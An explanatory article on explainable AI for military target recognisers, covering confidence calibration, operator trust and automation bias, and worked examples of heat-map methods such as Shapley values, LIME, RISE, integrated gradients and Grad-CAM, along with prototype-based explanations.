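# Explainable AI for military target recognition and whether it helps operators

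## What does a target recogniser do, and what is an explanation supposed to add?

A target recogniser is a machine-learning model that finds objects in sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as tank, truck or frigate. Engineers call the technology automatic target recognition (ATR), or aided target recognition when a person makes the final decision. Most current recognisers are deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. People don't write the model's rules, so they can't simply read them to find out why it labelled a given shape "tank". The field of explainable AI tries to supply that reason with an explanation, which is information that accompanies a model's output and is meant to show why the model gave it.

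Operators are the people who use the recogniser's output during a task, such as sonar operators, imagery analysts and gunners. An explanation might accurately reflect how the model works, operators might like it, or it might help them make better decisions. None of these implies the others, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

### From the sensor to the screen

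Military recognisers work on four main kinds of input. Visible-light or infrared cameras on drones, satellites or gunsights record a grid of pixel brightnesses. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes collected as the sensor moves, and works at night and through cloud. Sonar uses sound because light and radio waves fade quickly under water. It produces either images of the seabed or a record of the noise a vessel makes. Radio receivers store a signal as I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that give its amplitude and phase, which a classifier can use to identify the type of transmission or transmitter.

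*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design to 1993, when Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed a SAR system with three stages. Pre-screening discards the parts of a large scene that obviously hold no target. Discrimination examines the rest more closely to separate real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification then assigns each target a category, a model or even an individual identity. Researchers now usually call the first two stages detection, and many modern networks detect and classify targets in one pass.

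Suppose a drone's camera passes over a vehicle on a road. The detector outputs a box, described by four numbers for its position, width and height. The classifier computes one raw number for each class in its list. These numbers have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax commonly converts them by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. Raw outputs of 5 for tank, 1.5 for truck and 1 for bus become 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The largest is the confidence score. The converted numbers always add up to one, even when the vehicle is a combine harvester and the list has no class for it.

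The designers then set a threshold, and detections that score below it never reach the screen. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but hides more real targets. Each remaining detection appears as a labelled box, sometimes with its score, and the operator can accept it, reject it, ask for another look or pass it up the chain of command.

That choice applies only to objects the detector scored above its threshold. An explanation attached to a box may help someone reject a false alarm, but it can't reveal a tank the detector missed. Such misses are common when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Oksuz and colleagues, who tuned a road-scene detector's thresholds on familiar data and then ran it on a different set of images, where most of its errors were missed objects.

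### Why 0.95 need not mean right 95 times in 100

A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. For example, if a classifier gives ten items a score of 0.7 and gets seven of them right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). Calibration therefore describes a collection of outputs. A single detection is either right (1) or wrong (0), so a score of 0.7 differs from the outcome by 0.3 or 0.7.

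To measure calibration, analysts usually sort outputs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. If 100 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 80 are correct, while another 100 have an average score of 0.60 and 55 are correct, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05 and the error is 0.10. Lane counts 82 major metrics of this general kind, which suggests that researchers have not agreed on which is best.

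*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that the softmax calculation does not ensure that a score matches a real frequency. Many classifiers are over-confident, and the usual explanation is that a large model can memorise its training data and push its scores towards the maximum. But Lane's review cites a finding by Minderer and colleagues that recent models, especially those without convolutions (small filters that slide across an image), are among the best calibrated. Over-confidence should therefore be checked for in each recogniser rather than assumed.

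A recogniser calibrated in the laboratory may not stay calibrated in the field, though. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, describes high scores on wrong detections and low scores on correct ones. These errors vary by class, object size and region. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared models that label land cover from optical and SAR images together, and found that they tended to be over-confident in the cloudy parts, though its own method stayed close to calibrated. Standard ways to recalibrate a model need labelled examples from the new conditions, which a unit arriving somewhere new will often not have.

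How often a high score is correct also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose an invented recogniser gives a "tank" score of about 0.95 to 95% of tanks and 5% of trucks. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of the detections with that score are tanks. Over a district with 100 tanks and 10,000 trucks, the same recogniser would flag 95 tanks and 500 trucks, so fewer than one in six of those detections would be correct.

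A detector has to place a box around the object as well as name it. The box usually counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this rule suits small targets badly. They studied people in infrared drone images, who filled on average 0.09% of the frame. For a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high, an error of two pixels sideways and one vertically cuts the overlap to 0.30, which fails the rule, while the same error on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves about 0.87. When they trained a detector to match its confidence to the overlap rule, its calibration error rose in all three groups of images, from 0.0689 to 0.0761 in the group where people stood out least from the background. An operator may take a confidence of 0.95 to mean that a person is there,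 while an engineer may take it to mean that the box is accurate.

A well-calibrated confidence score gives the expected rate of error across many detections, but it cannot show which ones are wrong or why. An explanation might help operators see this. However, a score is easy to produce and quick to read, so an explanation should prove more useful than the score before anyone adds one to a crowded screen.

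### The recogniser inside a targeting system

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is an example of target recognition in use. All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of the workflow. Vision models search live satellite or drone video, and the user's screen shows each potential target in a yellow box. People review and validate the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detected target, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same interface.

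The recogniser therefore comes early, and later steps build on its label. Speed is the selling point. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff, and CSIS credits the system with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS holds that this need not reduce analytical rigour. It may be right, but Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, note that little detailed public data exists on whether the checks in recent operations were sufficient.

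Their paper also shows that a recogniser's label is seldom the only evidence. Radio direction-finding can detect dozens of emitters at once, but its accuracy falls with distance and an enemy can broadcast false signals, so a targeting cell will usually want imagery or SAR before it authorises a strike. The operator can then check a doubtful label against a second sensor, which may help more than any explanation of the first model's reasons. At the other extreme, Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates a satellite detection and sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with nobody there to read an explanation until afterwards.

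### What an explanation looks like

The most familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, an overlay that scores each pixel, region or signal sample by its supposed importance to the output. Each score is called an attribution. An example-based explanation shows stored cases that the model treats as similar, such as earlier images of the same vehicle type from the same angle. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the label. For example, removing the long barrel would have changed the label to "truck". A written explanation gives reasons in words, such as "tracked vehicle with turret", and often comes from a second model trained to produce such text.

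Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that software computes them for an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a recogniser whose workings people can follow. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe work on both approaches at the Pentagon's research agency.

They also separate understanding an individual decision from understanding the overall model. Asking why the model labelled this box a tank concerns one output, while asking whether it confuses tanks with excavators when there is snow on the ground concerns its general behaviour, which a single heat map will not show. An operator needs some knowledge of that general behaviour to know when to doubt an explanation of a single output, and may get it from training or a table of test results without any explanation on the screen.

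### Who asks, and what for

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, work through a military case in which a recogniser helps find a person whom a force means to kill or capture. Analysts operate it, a mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may later examine that order. The people involved want different things from an explanation. Developers want to find and fix faults. Testers want to know where the model will fail before anyone relies on it, and have time to run thousands of "what if" inputs. The analyst has to decide immediately whether to pass on a particular detection. The commander mostly sees what the analyst passes up, and has to weigh it against mission success and the risk to bystanders. An investigator needs the explanation as it stood when the order went out, so somebody must have stored it or be able to reproduce it exactly. Tomsett and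 colleagues note that the target would also want to know how the system works.

Explanations are meant to help operators catch errors. Gunning and Aha describe analysts who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to report and which to pursue, when such algorithms often produce false alarms. If an explanation exposes a bad reason for a detection, the analyst can discard it. Over time, the analyst might also learn when to trust the system. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

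Accountability is a separate argument for explanations, and it would hold even if they caught no errors. Nick Carroll argues on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, that military doctrine expects commanders to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public, which becomes hard if they cannot explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. The explanation must be accurate, because a commander who repeats a false reason in good faith has still not accounted for the decision.

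### Convincing is not the same as true

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose that most tanks in the training images stood on churned mud, and the model learned to respond to the mud. The mud is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the target. A faithful heat map would highlight the ground, which would look wrong and give the operator a good reason to hesitate. An unfaithful map might highlight the turret, which would be more plausible but also more harmful, because it would reassure the operator about a detection based on mud.

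Operators show automation bias when they accept machine advice that the available evidence should have led them to reject. They show algorithm aversion when they reject or discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is at least as good as the alternative. A persuasive explanation could reduce algorithm aversion but make automation bias worse.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a group critical of military AI, illustrates automation bias. The software rates a man as a likely combatant and lists his social media posts, contacts and movements as evidence. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the list and confirms the rating. The story can't show how often this happens, but it describes a real problem, which is that an explanation doesn't help if nobody has time to check it.

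Some medical evidence suggests that explanations can raise trust too far. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings gave an average trust rating of 7.3 to an AI without explanations and 8.8 to one with them. Their confidence in their own manual scoring averaged 8.4. The study concludes from these ratings and the participants' comments that the trust was misplaced. Ratings alone cannot establish that, because it depends on how often the trusted outputs were right, but they show how easily a gain in trust could be mistaken for a gain in performance.

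In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) doubts that trust needs explanations at all. He argues that a model with explanations can remain as opaque as one without, and that a wrong or misleading explanation may damage trust more than giving none. Soldiers trust dogs and each other without seeing how they think, and on this view an opaque system that has worked across a wide range of tests can earn trust in the same way. Wood does not reject explanations outright. His argument is strongest where the tests resemble the mission, and weakens when the weather, the terrain or the enemy's camouflage differs from anything in the tests. A good record is then weaker evidence that the next detection is right, and the operator has more reason to want to know what the label is based on.

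## How is a heat map of an image classifier's decision made?

A heat map of a classifier's decision starts from the score that the classifier gives one class for one image. Black-box methods cover parts of the image, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. White-box methods use the network's internal calculations to find how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Black-box methods are usually slower but easier to understand.

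### Three regions of one image

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a vehicle a "tank" score of 0.9. An engineer divides the picture into turret (T), hull (H) and background (B) and runs the classifier on every combination of visible regions, with the rest painted grey. The scores in this invented example are:

| Visible regions | "Tank" score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| T | 0.4 |
| H | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 |
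| T and H | 0.5 |
| T and B | 0.8 |
| H and B | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.9 |

One way to measure a region's importance is to remove it from the whole picture and see how far the score falls. Without the turret, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.4, so the turret gets 0.5. By the same method, the hull gets 0.1 and the background 0.4. These values add up to 1.0, more than the 0.9 they are supposed to explain.

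The classifier gives the turret alone a score of 0.4 and the background alone 0.3, which add up to 0.7, but it gives the two together 0.8. The extra 0.1 appears only when both are visible, so removing either one loses it. Removing them one at a time therefore counts it twice, and the two drops in score add up to 0.9 instead of 0.8.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deal with this by using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with a blank picture, uncovers the regions one at a time, and credits each with the resulting rise in score. Because the rise can depend on which regions are already visible, the calculation averages over every possible order. Three regions have six orders. The turret adds 0.4 in the three orders where it appears before the background and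 0.5 in the other three, so its average is 0.45. The background adds 0.3 when it appears before the turret and 0.4 when it appears after, so its average is 0.35. The hull always adds 0.10. The total is now 0.9, because the turret and the background each receive half of the extra 0.1 they add when both are visible.

The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

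Here φᵢ is the attribution of region i, and M is the number of regions. The sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in score when i is added to S.

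Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions: they account for the whole score, give nothing to an absent feature, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases that feature's contribution. This is a strong argument for using Shapley values to divide credit. It doesn't make 0.5 wrong for the turret, because removal measures how much the present score would drop if the turret alone disappeared, not how credit should be divided.

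### What the background's share would mean to an operator

The background's 0.35 is nearly two-fifths of the score, which means that the classifier is responding partly to the ground around the vehicle. An operator could easily misread the 0.35 as a 35% chance that the label is wrong. With the background covered, the vehicle scores only 0.5. If the display hides everything below 0.6, it might not have shown the same vehicle in a setting that added nothing to the score.

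That gives the operator a reason to hesitate, but the operator can't tell from the number whether the ground is good evidence. A heat map would colour fresh track marks red, which are a real sign of a tracked vehicle, but it would also colour a type of field red that only happens to appear with tanks in the training photos.

All of these figures also depend on the grey paint used to cover parts of the picture. A classifier needs a complete picture, so the engineer has to fill any gap, and the filling may look like evidence to the classifier. checkmaite's *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to making heat maps for detectors, describes a model that looks for white objects on a dark background. Black filling may barely change the score because it blends in, while white filling could imitate the target. The same problem would arise with a hot vehicle in an infrared image. The tutorial recommends the dataset's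 average grey, which is a sensible default, but a different filling could still produce a different map.

### Fitting a simple model to the covered copies

The table above needed eight runs of the classifier. Each extra region doubles the number, so ten regions need 1,024 runs and twenty need more than a million. Practical methods therefore try only a sample of the combinations.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, starts by dividing the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and records the classifier's score for every copy. Then it fits a simple formula to the results:

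g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

Each z′ is 1 if that superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey. Each w is a weight that the fitting procedure chooses, and w₀ is a constant. The procedure looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

The sum runs over the altered copies. For a copy z, f(z) is the classifier's real score, g(z′) is the simple formula's estimate, and π(z) is how much the copy counts. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) to exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original image, and σ controls how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. They also limit how many superpixels can have a non-zero weight, so that a person can understand the result. The heat map highlights the superpixels with the largest weights.

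The fitted weights depend on the choice of σ. If all eight copies in the tank example count equally, the weights are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.35, the same as the Shapley values. If only the original and the copies with one region missing count, the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the same as from removing one region at a time. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and do not generally give Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, keeps the fitting procedure but weights the copies so that it gives Shapley values.

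A LIME map also depends on how the software divides the image into patches, called superpixels. If a dark vehicle and its shadow are in the same patch, the map can't show which of them mattered. Some influences have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Covering patches won't reveal that the overall tint is responsible. The same problem would arise with a recogniser that responded to haze or a particular camera's contrast.

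### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without superpixels. Their method creates a small grid, 7 by 7 in the experiments, and sets each cell at random to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden). It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies it with the image, which darkens some areas. The classifier scores the masked image, and the method repeats the process thousands of times. The importance of a pixel is then:

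importance(λ) = [ 1 / (N × E[M]) ] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is the pixel, N is the number of masks, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, and Mᵢ(λ) is its value at that pixel, between 0 and 1. I is the image, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, f is the classifier's score, and E[M] is the average value of a mask at the pixel. If the masks had no soft edges, the formula would give the average score over the copies in which the pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains.

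If every combination is equally likely, the averages in the tank example are 0.65 for the turret, 0.60 for the background and 0.475 for the hull. Such averages are not shares of the score. The hull never adds more than 0.1, but its average is much higher because most copies that show the hull also show another region. The useful information is in the differences between regions. Heat-map software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, so the hull would appear blue and the turret red, and a viewer couldn't tell how far apart the numbers were.

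The masks have soft edges because hiding pixels independently could change the score erratically, and the number of possible masks would be enormous. Even a 7 by 7 grid has more than 500 trillion patterns, so the map is always an estimate from a sample of masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, describes the maps from RISE as smooth and noise-free. But Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, show several noisy maps and attribute the noise partly to sampling, especially when objects vary in size.

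### From classifiers to detectors

Covering part of an image may make a detector move the box, change the label or drop the detection. LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors, but according to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), they mainly explain the object's class and can't account for its location.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to cover both. Their method, D-RISE, runs the detector on each masked copy and compares every candidate box with the detection it is trying to explain:

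similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the usual measure of how accurately a detector has placed its box, with 1 for a perfect match. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two detections' lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when the lists are in the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and D-RISE omits this term for detectors that don't produce it. D-RISE replaces the classifier's score in the RISE formula with the highest similarity among the candidates.

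Suppose the original detection is a tank. On one masked copy, the best candidate overlaps the original box by 0.8, has probabilities of 0.6 for tank, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for bus, and has an objectness of 0.9. The class similarity is 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.88, and the product of overlap, class similarity and objectness is about 0.64. If the mask had shifted the box enough to cut the overlap to 0.3, the product would be about 0.24. Because the terms multiply, a candidate scores well only if all three are high.

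Maps made this way often extend outside the yellow box that an analyst sees, because a detector can also use an object's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues found detectors that relied on ski poles to find skis and on the tap to find a sink.

D-RISE can also examine an object that the detector missed, because a person can supply the box and label. In one example, the detector failed to report a backpack, yet the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had picked up some of the evidence and lost the object at a later stage. This is useful for investigating a missed tank afterwards but not for finding it at the time, because someone has to know the tank is there to draw the box.

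### Using gradients instead

White-box methods avoid most of the repeated runs. A gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Networks learn by calculating gradients backwards through their layers, so the software to do this already exists.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a heat map. In the neighbourhood of a particular image I₀, a complicated network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of its pixels:

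S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

For images close to the one being explained, the score for the chosen class is approximately S = w·I + b, where I is the image written as a list of pixel values, w is the list of gradients, one for each value, and b is a constant. The importance of a pixel is the size of its gradient, ignoring the sign. Colour images have three values per pixel, so the method keeps the largest of the three sizes.

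Simonyan and colleagues generated images to show what a network had learned about a class. They used the raw class score, before softmax, because a softmax score can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A heat map of the softmax score has the same ambiguity. A region may raise the confidence in "tank" only by making "truck" less likely, and the map won't distinguish this from direct evidence for "tank".

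A more serious problem is that the gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as one pixel brightens from 0 to 1, then stay at 1 however bright the pixel becomes. If the pixel's value is 2, making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the pixel gets no credit, even though it produced the whole score. High-confidence detections may well have this problem.

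Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this with integrated gradients. They start from a baseline, an image that carries no information, which is usually plain black. The method brightens the baseline gradually until it becomes the real image, and collects the gradients on the way:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the score, x is the real image and x′ is the baseline. Pixel i has the value xᵢ in the real image and x′ᵢ in the baseline, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real image. The integral is the average gradient along that path. For the single pixel above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The pixel moved from 0 to 2, so it gets the full credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

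The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the scores of the real image and the baseline. At each small step along the path, the score changes by the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in the score. Integrated gradients adds up the same products separately for each pixel, so the attributions must have the same total. Software approximates the path with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the difference in scores, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far off.

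In the tank example, the scores in the table fit the formula 0.4t + 0.1h + 0.3b + 0.1tb, where t, h and b are 1 for a visible region and 0 for a covered one. If the formula also holds while the regions fade in gradually, the plain gradient at the full image is 0.5 for t, 0.1 for h and 0.4 for b, which matches the results of removing one region at a time. Integrated gradients gives 0.45, 0.10 and 0.35, which matches the Shapley values.

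Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is always the smaller, while Shapley values divide the credit equally. They call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. Both sets of attributions add up to the score, so a correct total doesn't prove that a heat map is the right one.

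A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of zero, whatever its role in the decision, because the first term of the formula is zero. With a black baseline, the heat map can never highlight the black parts of a vehicle.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on larger features. The convolutional layers of an image network produce a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which has high values where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects but the grid still preserves their rough position. The method first gives each feature map a weight:

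wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score before softmax, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The sum covers all the cells, so wₖ is the average gradient. It estimates how much the class score would rise if that pattern were stronger. The heat map combines the feature maps using those weights:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )

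L(i, j) is the importance of the cell, and this time the sum covers all the feature maps. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. Suppose one feature map responds to long barrels and has a weight of 2 for "tank", while another responds to cargo beds and has a weight of −1. A cell with values of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.4. A cell with values of 0 and 0.8 would get −0.8, which becomes 0. An operator who sees that blank cell cannot tell that it contained evidence against the label, which may be what would expose a mistake.

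Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's heat maps closely resembled those made by covering patches of the image one by one, and took a small fraction of the computation. But Grad-CAM works poorly on some detectors. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, it highlighted all the objects of similar classes in the picture. In a convoy, a heat map for one doubtful truck would highlight the other trucks too.

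### Access, resolution and cost

| Method | Access needed | Finest detail | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Network internals | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Network internals | Pixel | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Grad-CAM | Network internals, including feature maps | One cell of the last feature map | One forward and one partial backward pass |
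| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Superpixel | One run per altered copy, often 1,000 or more |
| Exact Shapley values | Inputs and outputs | Chosen region | 2 to the power of the number of regions |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | Roughly one mask cell | 4,000 to 8,000 runs in the original tests |
| D-RISE | Inputs and outputs | Roughly one mask cell | 5,000 runs in most of the original tests |

A military buyer's access to a recogniser may determine which heat-map methods it can use, before it considers their quality. If the supplier won't reveal the network's internals, the buyer needs a black-box method, which can only infer what the network did from its behaviour on altered images. The documentation of xaitk-saliency, an open-source heat-map toolkit, lists security concerns and contracts as reasons to use such methods.

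The overlay also shows less fine detail than its crisp appearance suggests. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last feature maps measured 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a distant person 4 pixels wide and 12 high would fit inside one cell. Enlarging the map makes it smooth but adds no information. Gradients do give a value for every pixel, but Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) note in their survey, *xAI-CV*, that the maps are often noisy and hard to read.

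Masking is too slow for most live use. On a graphics processor common at the time, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, a slower one. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain each prediction of a large image network with LIME. Faster processors have shortened these times, but the classifier still has to run thousands of times. D-RISE can explain every detection in an image from the same set of masked runs, so a crowded scene takes little longer than one with few objects.

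Using fewer masks is quicker but less reliable. The checkmaite tutorial compares two maps of the same person, one made with 200 masks and the other with 1,000. The second map was less noisy and highlighted the face, arms and foot. With too few masks, patches of background can look important because they were, by chance, visible at the same time as the person. Small boxes need more masks, which makes the method slower for aerial surveillance, where small boxes are normal. The tutorial advises engineers to reserve the method for selected images, such as those on which two models disagree.

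### Toolkits and recent work

Engineers rarely need to program these methods themselves, because software libraries provide them. Captum's *API Reference* lists plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME, Kernel SHAP, sampled Shapley values and one-at-a-time covering for networks built with PyTorch, a common programming framework. The xaitk-saliency toolkit mainly provides black-box methods, including RISE and D-RISE. Its *v0.10.0* release added MC-RISE, a variant for classifiers, and reworked the code for the Pentagon's JATIC testing programme.

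*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) uses the toolkit to compare two detectors trained on drone images. Their accuracy was similar, at 30.8 and 25.9 out of 100 on a standard measure, and both found the same pedestrians with high confidence. But the heat maps showed that one detector relied more on heads and feet and the other on torsos. An engineer might therefore test the first on people standing behind low walls, which would hide their feet. The paper leaves open whether any measurable property of a heat map predicts how well a detector will cope with new data.

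Many recent recognisers use vision transformers, which lack the convolutional layers Grad-CAM was designed for. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others, a mechanism known as attention. Early substitutes for Grad-CAM combined the attention values from successive layers, but Nguyen and colleagues report that attention alone can be misleading and that later methods combine it with gradients.

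Other recent work refines the older methods. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that depends on the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts the many variants by their path and baseline, and finds that all the path methods it covers keep the total correct. One of these methods, Integrated Hessians, assigns credit to pairs of features, so it could report the extra 0.1 from the turret and background together separately instead of dividing it between them. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines how the choice of patches affects LIME's explanations of document images.

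Different methods can produce visibly different maps of the same decision. Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods*, applied ten methods to one network that classifies radio galaxies. They preferred Grad-CAM and two of its relatives because those maps highlighted the bright regions astronomers use to tell the classes apart, while most of the others spread across noise or whole columns of pixels. But they judged the maps by eye, which measures plausibility. If the network had been using the noise, the maps that highlighted it would have been the accurate ones.

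## What do examples, counterfactuals and written reasons explain instead?

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but often doesn't show which feature in that part mattered. If the middle of a vehicle is red on the map, the model may have responded to the turret, an open hatch or the heat of an engine. Other explanations are meant to be more specific. They show similar vehicles, change the picture until the label changes, or give the reasons in words.

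### Similar cases

An operator who doubts a label might ask which known vehicles the model treats as similar to this one. Before a network computes its class scores, it converts the image into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, which engineers call features. Software can run all the training images through the network once, store their features, and then find the stored images closest to a new detection. A common measure of distance is:

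d(a, b) = √ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th features of the two images. Suppose each image has only two features, with values (6, 2) for the new vehicle, (5, 2) for a stored tank and (2, 5) for a stored truck. The new vehicle's distance is 1 from the tank and 5 from the truck, so the screen shows the tank.

The nearest image may be unusual, so some methods instead use prototypes, typical cases that each stand for many. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a network that learned 15 prototypes of handwritten digits and labels a new digit by its distances from them. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with prototypes. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and wing bars resemble those of typical clay-coloured sparrows. The network scores how closely the parts match its prototypes, multiplies each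 score by a weight and adds up the results. These comparisons produce the label, whereas a search for neighbours starts after the model has produced one.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, uses the term "case-based" only for prototypes that can be traced to a whole example, such as one patient's scan. An operator should know whether the prototype on the screen is a whole example or only a part, because a truck can easily have one part that looks like part of a tank.

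Two images can also be close for a reason that nobody looking at them would guess. If the network has learned to respond to churned mud, the nearest neighbours of a truck on mud may be tanks on mud, and the operator will probably assume that the model matched their shapes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta and Jutte, 2020) argues that prototypes themselves need explaining for this reason. The paper's method adds text on how much visual characteristics such as colour and texture mattered to the match.

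### Examples chosen to teach

The nearest cases are not always the most informative ones. Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson, and looks for the training examples most likely to bring a learner to the model's conclusion. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, give the rule, which for a finite number of possible sets is:

P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) × P_T(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) × P_T(D′)

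D is a set of examples and Θ is the model's conclusion. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who has studied D will reach that conclusion. P_T(D) is any initial preference for certain sets, such as small ones. The sum runs over all the sets under consideration. If there are two sets with equal initial preference, and a learner would conclude "tank" with a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second, the first gets a probability of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75.

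Because the rule selects pictures that support the model's conclusion, it could choose those that best support a mistake when the model is wrong. Folke and colleagues reduced this danger by requiring each set to contain four labelled images: a correct "yes", a correct "no", a false alarm and a miss. Their learner was a second program with the same design as the model, fitted to only those four images. They sampled 10,000 sets and chose among those that made the learner almost certain to give the model's answer.

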